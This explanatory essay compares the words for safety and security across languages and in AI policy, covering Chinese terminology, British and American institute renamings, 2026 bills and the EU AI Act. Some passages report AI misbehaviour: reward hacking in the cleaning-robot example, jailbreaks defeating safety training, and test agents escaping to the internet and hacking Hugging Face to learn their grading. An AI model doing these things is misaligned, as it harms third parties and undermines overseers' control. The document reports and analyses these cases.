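Even within the nuclear industry, *sécurité* has a second, wider meaning. GAENA's *La sûreté des installations nucléaires de base*, a briefing by retired staff of the French atomic energy commission, describes nuclear *sûreté* as one component of nuclear *sécurité*, alongside others such as radiation protection. GAENA's *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire* (2024) attributes the differences to company culture. Etymology does little to distinguish the words, since both come from the Latin *securus*. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Operational reliability* (2019),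 an engineering reference article, calls their definitions confusing because the content is "totally different" depending on the sector.

So English is not unusual in having two words. Pairs that consistently separate accidents from attacks may be rarer, and the English pair isn't one of them, since power engineers call a grid "secure" when it can withstand equipment failures.

### Compounds, brackets and borrowed English

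Engineers whose language has one word for both safety and security usually add another word to show which they mean. The Chinese version of IEC 61508 has *gongneng anquan* (功能安全, functional safety) in its title, and the Chinese versions of the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 use the same phrase or an extension of it. For security, Chinese standards use *xinxi anquan* (信息安全, information security) and *wangluo anquan* (网络安全, cybersecurity). Anyone who knows these phrases can tell functional safety from cybersecurity.

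The compounds are less clearly separated from one another. Zhao points to three Chinese standards for connected and electric vehicles that have *xinxi anquan* in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones. French titles are more ambiguous because *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. The French title of IEC 61508 calls functional safety *sécurité fonctionnelle*, while ISO's *Security and resilience* (2018) is *Sécurité et résilience* in French.

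Another remedy is to put the English word in brackets, as the French parliament did, or to borrow it. The Toulouse engineering school ENSEEIHT offers a course called *Définitions et techniques de base de la Sécurité et Safety*. In the title, *sécurité* means only security, but the course teaches students to distinguish the fields of "sécurité (security et safety)", where the word covers both. Some French-speaking researchers write *sécurité-innocuité* (harmlessness) for safety and *sécurité-immunité* (immunity) for security. These terms are clumsy, but they make it fairly clear whether the harm comes from the system or is done to it.

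The two concepts blur again when the single word is translated into English. Havtil's *Societal safety in a new era*, a page by Norway's offshore industry regulator, uses "societal safety" and "societal security" for what appears to be one Norwegian concept. It then explains that societal security has grown to include "security and terrorism".

### Zhao's proposal for Chinese

Zhao, of Wuhan University, proposed in May 2026 that Chinese computer scientists and engineers stop translating "security" as *anquan*. They would write *anbao* (安保) instead, or *anbaoxing* when they mean the property of being secure, and keep *anquan* for safety. Laws, standards and institutions would keep their official names. For example, an author citing a standard on information security would write *xinxi anquan* and note at first use that the article calls this field *xinxi anbao*.

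His main reason is that the compounds name particular fields but not the general ideas. Functional safety has a settled Chinese term, but safety as a whole does not. *Xitong anquan* could mean either system safety or system security, and *anquan* alone is even more ambiguous. Security as a whole also lacks its own term. Zhao asks where guards, supply chains and con artists who talk their way past reception would belong if security were only information security plus cybersecurity.

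The ambiguity is worse when a writer needs both ideas in one phrase. English-speaking engineers use "security-informed safety" to mean checking how attacks could undermine an argument that a system is safe. Translated into Chinese with the usual word for each concept, the phrase becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

Zhao also argues that the ambiguity could hide dangers. His example is the self-driving car with the altered software update, which invalidates the manufacturer's claim to have dealt with every hazard it identified. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers might ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not for an analysis of possible attackers or evidence that the car checks where its updates come from. This is plausible, but the review he describes is hypothetical.

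Zhao chose *anbao* because Chinese speakers already use it for protection against people. For example, China's embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies have an *anbao* liaison arrangement to protect staff and projects. The word also combines easily with other words. He rejects *anfang* (安防) because it suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, and *baomixing* (保密性) because it covers only confidentiality.

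He considers three objections, and regards the first as the strongest:

- **It is too late to change.** Laws, textbooks and professional qualifications already use *anquan* for security. Zhao replies that new papers and courses can start using both terms without renaming anything. The longer *anquan* sits in checklists and databases, he adds, the more it shapes what organisations record, so entrenchment is also a reason to hurry. If *anbao* turns out not to help, people will stop using it.
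- ***Anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term.** Neither did "firewall", "sandbox" or "cloud", he replies. He even likes its flavour of public protection, because security involves more than cryptography and scanning for software flaws.
- **Safety and security are intertwined, so there is no point in separating them.** Zhao answers that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need a word for each. Engineers can study how an attack leads to an accident only if they can name both.

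The third reply is convincing. The first is weaker, because for years readers would have to know both vocabularies, and someone searching for *anbao* would miss most of the existing literature. A new word also wouldn't settle where the boundary lies. Zhao's glossary puts resistance to "misuse" under AI security, but it is still unclear whether a chatbot that answers a criminal's question without being tricked has an *anquan* problem or an *anbao* problem, and English speakers disagree about the same case even though they have two words.

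### Counting the neighbours of "safety" and *anquan*

If the vocabulary makes a difference, it might show up in government documents. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China. Their collection covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the EU AI Act, the US Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They slid a window of 15 words along each text and counted how often two terms fell inside it together. The terms most closely associated with safety differed:

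| Texts | Term | Closest neighbour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | safety | health | 0.517 |
| US | safety | robustness | 0.383 |
| China | *anquan* | stability (*wending*, 稳定) | 0.242 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. On their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must stay in line with the political order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it makes international coordination hard even when everybody wants it.

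The scores deserve a closer look. They are a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows containing the first term, P(y) the share containing the second, and P(x, y) the share containing both. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that neither appears without the other.

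In the US texts, "safety" appears in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and both together in 14. The published figures imply about 2,010 windows in total. If the two terms were unrelated, they would share about 2 windows (280 × 15 / 2,010). The actual 14 is nearly seven times as many, which gives the score of 0.383.

But if a 15-word window moves along one word at a time, a single mention of a word falls inside 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows, as does "reliability", second on the US list, so each count is what one mention would produce. The finding that Americans think of AI safety as an engineering property seems to rest largely on one mention of each word.

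The EU result is based on much more text. "Health" appears in 975 windows, and 715 of those also contain "safety". Much of that overlap probably comes from the AI Act's repeated phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The phrase is a fair sign of the law's roots in product safety, but its repetitions are closer to one observation than to hundreds of separate ones.

The Chinese score looks low mainly because *anquan* is so common. It appears in about 37% of the Chinese windows, while "safety" appears in 22% of the EU windows and 14% of the US ones. A term that common often appears alongside most other terms by chance. Even if every window with "stability" also contained *anquan*, the score would be only 0.26. In fact, 128 of the 135 do, so the score of 0.242 is close to the maximum and doesn't indicate a weaker link than the EU's 0.517.

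Part of that frequency comes from translation, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang's counts allow a rough correction. Counting every window that contains either or both English words raises the EU share from 22% to 27% and the US share from 14% to 25%. This closes about a third of the EU's gap with China and about half of the US gap. The remaining gap could reflect a difference in policy or just a different mix of documents.

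*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it appears as a single point in the Chinese network, whatever the government thinks about the two concepts. The EU and US networks have a separate point for each word. This weakens another of Guo and Zhang's arguments. They take the single Chinese point, which is connected to both technical and political terms, as evidence that Chinese policy dissolves the distinction between technical safety and national security.

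The link with stability is better evidence, because writers don't have to put *wending* next to *anquan* in Chinese. But *wending* doesn't always refer to social order. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to offer a "safe, stable and continuous" service, where "stable" is about keeping the service running. Someone would have to read the passages to find out which meaning is more common.

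### Does the single word cause the confusion?

One word can carry two concepts. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic study, paraphrased the English, German and Chinese terms in very simple words that exist in all three languages. It identified two senses of *anquan* and found larger differences between the languages than many people would expect. Zhao complains that Chinese engineers have to explain the difference between safety and security every time, but he doesn't claim that they can't tell the two apart.

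German engineers built up expertise in functional safety even though German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. Before IEC 61508 existed, the German pre-standard DIN V 19250 already sorted protective equipment into eight classes according to the risk it had to control, and the international standard later included a similar method. German inspection companies certify safety controllers for customers all over the world. Compounds such as *funktionale Sicherheit* seem to have been clear enough for this work. The single word may still have caused some misunderstandings that Germany's large machine industry and well-established inspectors made up for.

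English, by contrast, has a separate word for each concept. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2016) found that "safety" and "security" both have several senses in ordinary English, and that everyday usage only partly follows the distinctions specialists make. Spiekermann quotes Wikipedia definitions in which security is protection from harm and safety is being protected against harm. Even with two words available, AI researchers and policymakers mix up "AI safety" and "AI security", according to Lin and colleagues.

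English has a gap too, because it has no common noun for the opposite of "safety". In a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, Blokland and Reniers report that Google Scholar had about 8,800 results for "unsafety" in March 2018, compared with 1.09 million for "insecurity". Engineers rarely use the word "unsafety", though they have written extensively about accidents.

Many languages may have good reason to use one word for both, because a general word for not being in danger is useful. English doesn't really have one. Schnieder and colleagues drew one cause-and-effect diagram for the safety terms in ISO/IEC Guide 51 and another for a set of security terms, and the two had the same structure. In both, harm may follow when something dangerous meets something worth protecting.

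These cases suggest that a shared word is neither necessary nor sufficient for the confusion. It probably makes confusion more likely in places with no room for an explanation, such as a title, a database field or a line in a checklist. Zhao's proposal would make this easy to test. Researchers could give two groups of Chinese reviewers the same safety case, using *anquan* throughout in one version and *anbao* for security in the other, and count how many in each group ask about attackers.

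## How did "AI safety" and "AI security" get their present meanings?

For years, English-speaking AI researchers used "AI safety" and "AI security" for different problems, and the communities working on them had little to do with each other. "AI safety" meant preventing very capable machines from harming people, while "AI security" meant protecting machine-learning systems from tampering.

Lin and colleagues date the early safety work to the mid-2000s. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at everything, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Researchers wanted such systems to stay under human control and to pursue goals that suit humanity, which they now call alignment. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips,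 including people. An industrial engineer would recognise this as a safety problem, because nobody hacked the machine or intended the harm, but would have no failure rate to consult, because no such machine had been built.

The security work grew out of a more mundane problem, spam. By 2004, computer scientists were studying how spammers could reword messages to fool a filter that learns from examples. About a decade later, others found that they could make a program mistake a photograph of a school bus for an ostrich by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

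### Accidents first, attackers later

In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to connect worries about superintelligence to systems that engineers could already build, so they wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Their running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it might switch off its camera. While trying different mopping techniques, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket.

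The paper lists security as one related field and "abuse", the use of machine learning to hurt people, as another. So in 2016, a chatbot that helps a criminal would have counted as neither a safety problem nor a security problem.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how later authors drew the boundary between the two terms differently. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put many security problems under AI safety in 2021, whereas Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, treated AI safety as part of AI security in 2023. In the same year Heidy Khlaaf separated alignment, system safety and security into three subjects, while Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe argued for a broader idea of AI safety that includes the people and institutions around a system.

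Research on "AI safety" started with runaway machines, but there was good reason to expand it to include people who use AI to cause harm. Someone who fears a catastrophe cares mainly about the outcome, and a pandemic would kill as many people if a terrorist engineered it with an AI model's help as if a misaligned AI did so alone. Qi and colleagues note that attackers have become a larger part of safety work, particularly in research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

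### Separate money for accidents and attacks

American research funders kept the older boundary between safety and security. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's civilian research, invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Qi and colleagues point out that the programme explicitly excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, was already paying for that work through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme it had announced in 2019.

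A project to test whether a self-driving car would recognise a stop sign in fog would suit the NSF programme. If the test instead used a sign that a prankster had put stickers on, the NSF would turn the project down and DARPA might take it, even though the camera, the software and the danger to pedestrians would be the same.

The techniques overlap too. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that tested a defence against adversarial examples. It found that such a defence could fail to stop attackers and still make a model much better at handling ordinary image damage, such as blur or noise, a benefit that a funder who looked only at attacks would have missed.

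None of this proves that the split did damage. Proposals are easier to judge when the call is narrow, and research on attacks on AI did get funding from another agency. The arrangement would be worse for research that suited neither programme. This may have included studies of criminals using an unaltered chatbot, since the NSF programme had little to do with criminals and GARD was about deceiving AI systems rather than using them.

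### Jailbreaks bring the two communities together

Chatbots made it much harder to keep the safety and security communities apart. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a safety measure that came out of alignment research. Users then attack that training with jailbreaks, and security researchers know the most about attacks.

Researchers disagreed about whether jailbreaks mattered. Critics quoted by Qi and colleagues pointed out that when a jailbroken model of the time explained how to build a bomb, the instructions were naive and impractical, so there was little danger. The reply from a security perspective is that the developer promised the model would refuse, so anyone who can get around the refusal has found a flaw, whether or not today's answers would help a bomber. Researchers can work on that flaw before models become capable enough for it to matter. This argument has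 held up well, because models have become much more capable since 2024.

Qi and colleagues also defend safety training against the opposite complaint, that it is worthless if a jailbreak gets past it. Most chatbot users aren't attacking the model. Training that stops it from giving harmful answers to ordinary questions reduces accidental harm, even though it does little to stop determined attackers.

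Some users are hard to place in either group. In 2016, people deliberately fed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, which soon began posting abuse of its own. Many of them were curious or bored rather than criminal. Whether Tay was a safety failure or a security failure depends on whether such users count as adversaries.

### The official definitions

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use.

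As Qi and colleagues describe, NIST also recommends learning about safety from fields such as transport and healthcare, and about security from its own Cybersecurity Framework. Industrial plants already divide their standards between safety and security.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, used "safety" in a much broader sense that included misuse. The 2026 edition, published in February, still sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, all under the title "AI Safety".

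The definitions differ most over deliberate misuse of a model that works normally:

| Source | Safety | Security | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Accidents from poor design | A related field | A separate topic, "abuse" |
| NIST framework (2023) | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Unclear |
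| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Harmful outcomes, including from misuse | Resilience to technical interference | Safety |
| Lin and colleagues | Unintended harm | Intentional attacks on a system | Security if the user needs a jailbreak, otherwise unclear |

The phrase "unauthorised use" makes NIST's entry unclear. A customer who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent has a valid account but is breaking the terms of service. A lawyer might call that unauthorised, while a network engineer, who sees only a valid login, probably would not.

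Qi and colleagues worry about how such differences could affect lawmaking. In a hypothetical case, academics might ask for "AI safety" rules and assume that these will cover attacks. Policymakers who are used to separating safety from security could then write rules about accidents alone, without anyone noticing the omission. In 2024, a panel of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the American government, debated how much NIST's new AI Safety Institute should cover. Some people objected to an expanded definition of AI safety, and others replied that the institute could not meet its safety goals without one.

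### Britain changes "Safety" to "Security"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. In the institute's founding paper, the government defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. The institute's safety work therefore included the use of AI by terrorists and hackers from the beginning.

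On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, as he prepared to attend the Munich Security Conference. The founding paper and the announcement compare as follows:

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | AI Security Institute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Kept, with more emphasis |
| Weak safeguards, such as those a jailbreak can defeat | Included | Kept |
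| AI escaping human control | Included | Kept, though the announcement stressed misuse |
| Bias and discrimination | Included, as an effect on society | Dropped |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Crime mentioned more generally | Named as priorities, with a new team shared with the Home Office |
| Power to regulate companies | None | None |

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but the same announcement changed some of it by creating a team on criminal misuse and ruling out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. But most entries in the table stayed the same. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the original subject of AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post from October, cites "three years of experience" with advanced models, which includes time under the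 old name.

The government said the new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The founding paper partly supports his claim. It gave weapons and cyberattacks a prominent place, but it also committed the institute to examining biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Politics probably mattered as well. Three days before the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

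The removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's scope drew the sharpest criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut it. The cut can be defended on the grounds that Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection, while few other bodies can test whether a model helps somebody make a pathogen. But those regulators, unlike the AI Security Institute, do not routinely get to examine new models before release.

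Khlaaf and West have a more basic objection that applies to both the old name and the new one. They argue that AI companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety" had already replaced established safety engineering with vaguer ideas of their own, and that this lowered the standard for military uses of AI. If they are right, an institute that moves from "safety" to "security" is swapping one loosely defined label for another. To fix this, they would want an agreed limit on acceptable risk, like Starr's limit for nuclear power.

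### America drops both words

The American institute began inside NIST in the same month as the British one, after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
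|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines | For safety, security and testing | Kept, mainly for security |
| Voluntary testing agreements with AI companies | Yes | Kept |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Kept, as the main focus |
| Ways to identify AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
| Known harms from existing systems | Yes | Not listed |
| Comparing American AI with that of rival countries | Not listed | Added |
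| Searching rivals' AI for backdoors and foreign influence | Not listed | Added |
| Opposing foreign rules that burden American companies | Not listed | Added |

Lutnick explained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long. This is hard to reconcile with the new mandate, which focuses more on national security than the old one did. He seems to have objected to regulation and to work on social harms rather than to testing for weapons.

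The change began before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its instructions to outside scientists working with the institute, and had asked them instead to work on reducing "ideological bias". Bias therefore remained an American concern, but the word was used with a different meaning.

Two versions of a Senate bill allow something close to a controlled comparison of the old name and the new one. The 2024 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog on AI and law, would have formally established the AI Safety Institute to develop voluntary guidelines and standards, and would have provided for testbeds with national laboratories. Senators reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026 as S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence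 Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The announcement from Senator Young's office (2026) lists voluntary standards, new assessment tools and testbeds with national laboratories, but names CAISI instead of the Safety Institute. Young and his colleagues evidently thought that much the same work could go ahead under a name without "safety" in it.

An outsider can't learn much about either institute's work from its name. Britain added "security" to its institute's name but continued to fund alignment. The United States removed "safety" without adding "security", but still moved its institute's work towards security. The American institute may now have a third name. The British institute's October post mentions working with a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably CAISI renamed. If so, the name now refers to superintelligence, the subject that AI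 safety researchers started with.

### An attack without a human attacker

In 2026 several incidents made the old division of labour look awkward. The most prominent involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got access to the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded.

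Hugging Face had intruders in its computers, which is a security breach under any definition. For OpenAI, the same event was a safety failure, because its system harmed its surroundings and the company had not intended this. The event does not fit Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security, because the AI system carried out the attack and no human had decided to attack anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan say the AI safety community largely treats these incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse if agents learn to reason covertly. A cybersecurity specialist would more naturally ask how the agents reached the internet and which weakness let them into Hugging Face. Both questions are sensible, and their answers depend on each other. If a test environment holds a thousand ordinary programs without an escape, that is little evidence that it will hold a model looking for a way out. A good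 barrier is still useful, though, even if nobody ever solves alignment.

*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), an October article for *TIME*, describes a clash between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026) gives a cybersecurity specialist's side. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to brief senators on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Lee complains that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity, forensics or incident response, whose specialists investigate break-ins and clean up after them.

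That complaint is fair, since the meeting was held in a year of AI break-ins. Lee's other argument is weaker. Hinton had called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not unreasonable", and Lee asks why, if people believe such numbers, nobody is cashing out their retirement savings. But people who accept that estimate can be very worried and still keep their savings, because they have a 90% chance of needing a pension and Americans who withdraw the money early usually pay a penalty.

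### Should the British institute have legal powers?

In late 2026, Britain is debating the AI Security Institute's authority rather than its name. In its October post, the institute warns that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It wants to help the industry develop best practice, which might later become formal standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

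The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee see the lack of compulsion as a problem. Their November 2026 report *Guardrails for growth*, subtitled *AI safety and security*, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These include having no legal powers to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system.

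The institute's reliance on cooperation has some advantages. Companies may talk more freely to researchers who cannot punish them, and best practice is easier to revise than a law, which helps when the technology is changing so fast. But a company can withdraw its cooperation when the institute most needs it, such as just before it releases a model with embarrassing test results. Parliament could address this by giving the power to a separate regulator and keeping the institute as its technical adviser.

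### The American proposals of 2026

Washington has had a similar argument about whether to compel companies, and the words "safety" and "security" both appear across the rival proposals. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 has "Innovation and Security" in its title. According to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure how well advanced models can hack. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the order ruled out mandatory licensing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, replied the same day that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

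Ten days later, the administration used a compulsory power after all. Someone had reported that users could get around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and potentially get unrestricted help with hacking. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting the models or letting foreign nationals use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mills recounts that Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

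All three kinds of protection were involved. Safety training had taught the models what to refuse, a security flaw made it possible to bypass that training, and the government responded with a national security tool. Qi and colleagues had told critics of jailbreak research that a broken safeguard matters in itself. That argument had become a reason for the government to intervene.

On 18 September Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to Mills, the bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Although the bill has "Security" in its name, the press release carried by Targeted News Service announced it as legislation "on AI Safety".

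Other proposals use the words differently. *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, from House Science Committee Republicans, is mainly about making AI systems themselves secure. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes "AI security" testbeds that would examine models' capabilities as well as their weaknesses. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would also order an audit of how well companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy.

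In November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office (2026) presented the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. Jacobs justified it by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and said AI threatened public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from the same month, uses both terms in its title but describes itself as a "framework for AI security".

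| Proposal | Word in the title | Main measures | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Security | NSA tests models before release | National security |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Security | Better protection for AI systems, more coordination | Security of the systems |
| SAFE AI Act | Safe | Safety frameworks, incident reports, fines, emergency power to stop a model | Public safety, hacking and national security |
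| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Both | Hazard levels, examiners inside companies, liability | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

The choice of agency may matter more than the wording. The NSA has expertise in hacking and access to secrets that civilian testers lack, so it is a reasonable choice to test whether a model could attack a power grid. But it has no particular expertise in medicine, and the review that Mills describes would not check whether a model misses tumours in some groups of patients. Under the American AI Security Act, an AI system could pass the only compulsory test and still be unsafe in the ordinary engineering sense.

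None of the bills that Mills covers had reached a floor vote by 20 September. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November, and its sponsors were asking for comments on the planned text. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* borrows the most from older industries. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels for AI within six months and set safeguards for each level. It bases this scheme on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Examiners would work inside the AI companies, as they do in large banks and nuclear power plants.

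Those examples also show that a single scale could miss some risks. Biosafety levels mainly cover how to keep microbes from infecting laboratory staff or escaping by accident. The United States has separate rules, including background checks and inventories, to prevent theft of the most dangerous microbes. A virus can't learn where a laboratory's security is weak, so the laboratory can plan containment and security separately. The framework would put weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control on one scale, though each may need different safeguards. Securing a model's weights protects against theft, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from seeking help with a weapon or a model from hacking its way out during a test.

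## How does EU law divide safety from security in AI?

The European Union's AI Act already places legal requirements on AI companies, while Britain and the United States still argue over whether to. The Act entered into force in August 2024, although many of its requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026, postponing several deadlines and rewriting the definition of a "safety component". That definition helps decide whether an AI system faces the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

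The AI Act defines risk as engineers usually do, but it does not define safety or cybersecurity. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, the Act exempts a camera system that only guards an army base, but may not exempt the same system in a railway station.

### What counts as a safety component

A part of a product or AI system can be a safety component if it performs a safety function, such as stopping a lift door from closing on somebody's hand. It can also be one if its failure may endanger "the health and safety of persons or property", whatever the part is for. For example, an AI system that sets a lift's speed to save electricity could meet this second condition, because passengers could be hurt if it went wrong.

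The July amendment added that a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, determines that purpose. The European Union said the old definition was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as performing a safety function.

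Under a further new paragraph, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies regardless of its label. This largely prevents providers from excluding a door sensor, for example, by calling it a convenience feature.

The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the AI Act, or be such a product itself. The product must also be of a kind that needs assessment by an outside body, so being a safety component does not make a system high-risk on its own.

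AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to run. The recital's two examples, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The recital also draws the Act's most explicit line between safety and security by stating that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components.

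Suppose a waterworks buys two AI systems, one to monitor the pressure in its pipes and one to detect intruders on its computer network. EU law classifies the pressure monitor as high-risk, so its provider must manage its risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. The intrusion detector is not classified as high-risk, even though an intruder it misses might change the amount of chlorine in the water.

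The recital gives fire alarms as an example of a safety component, though a broken one hurts nobody unless there is a fire. So the fact that a broken intrusion detector hurts nobody unless an intruder turns up is a weak reason to exclude it. A more practical defence is that security software has to change quickly as attackers change their methods, and nobody wants every spam filter at a power company to go through the high-risk procedures. Other EU laws also require operators of essential services to protect their networks.

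The exclusion is open to challenge because it appears in a recital, which helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The definition of a safety component does not mention cybersecurity. The intrusion detector arguably falls under the new paragraph on AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, although that paragraph was written to limit the exception for convenience features.

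The European Commission evidently reads the Act the other way. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines clearly distinguish a "safety component" from a "cybersecurity component". The draft also counts AI as a safety component if it supervises another system that performs a safety function. An AI system that watches a plant's safety controllers for tampering is therefore hard to classify, because it supervises a safety system but solely for cybersecurity. The Saudi plant attacked with Triton could have used such a system.

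The word "solely" may also affect what companies sell. The exclusion does not cover a monitoring tool that looks for both failing pumps and hackers, but a supplier could avoid the high-risk rules for the part that detects hackers by selling it as a separate product.

### Risk management and cybersecurity in the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and estimate the risks the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. This resembles the hazard analysis in IEC 61508, but it has no numerical scale like that standard's safety integrity levels, and it also covers fundamental rights. Article 9 would therefore cover a waiting list that disadvantages one group of patients, even if nobody's health suffered.

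Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises robustness as resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults, then covers measures against cyberattacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial factors that can change a machine-learning model's output. Both kinds can affect the model's inputs, its training data or the model itself, so the line between robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15 depends largely on whether the disruption is intentional.

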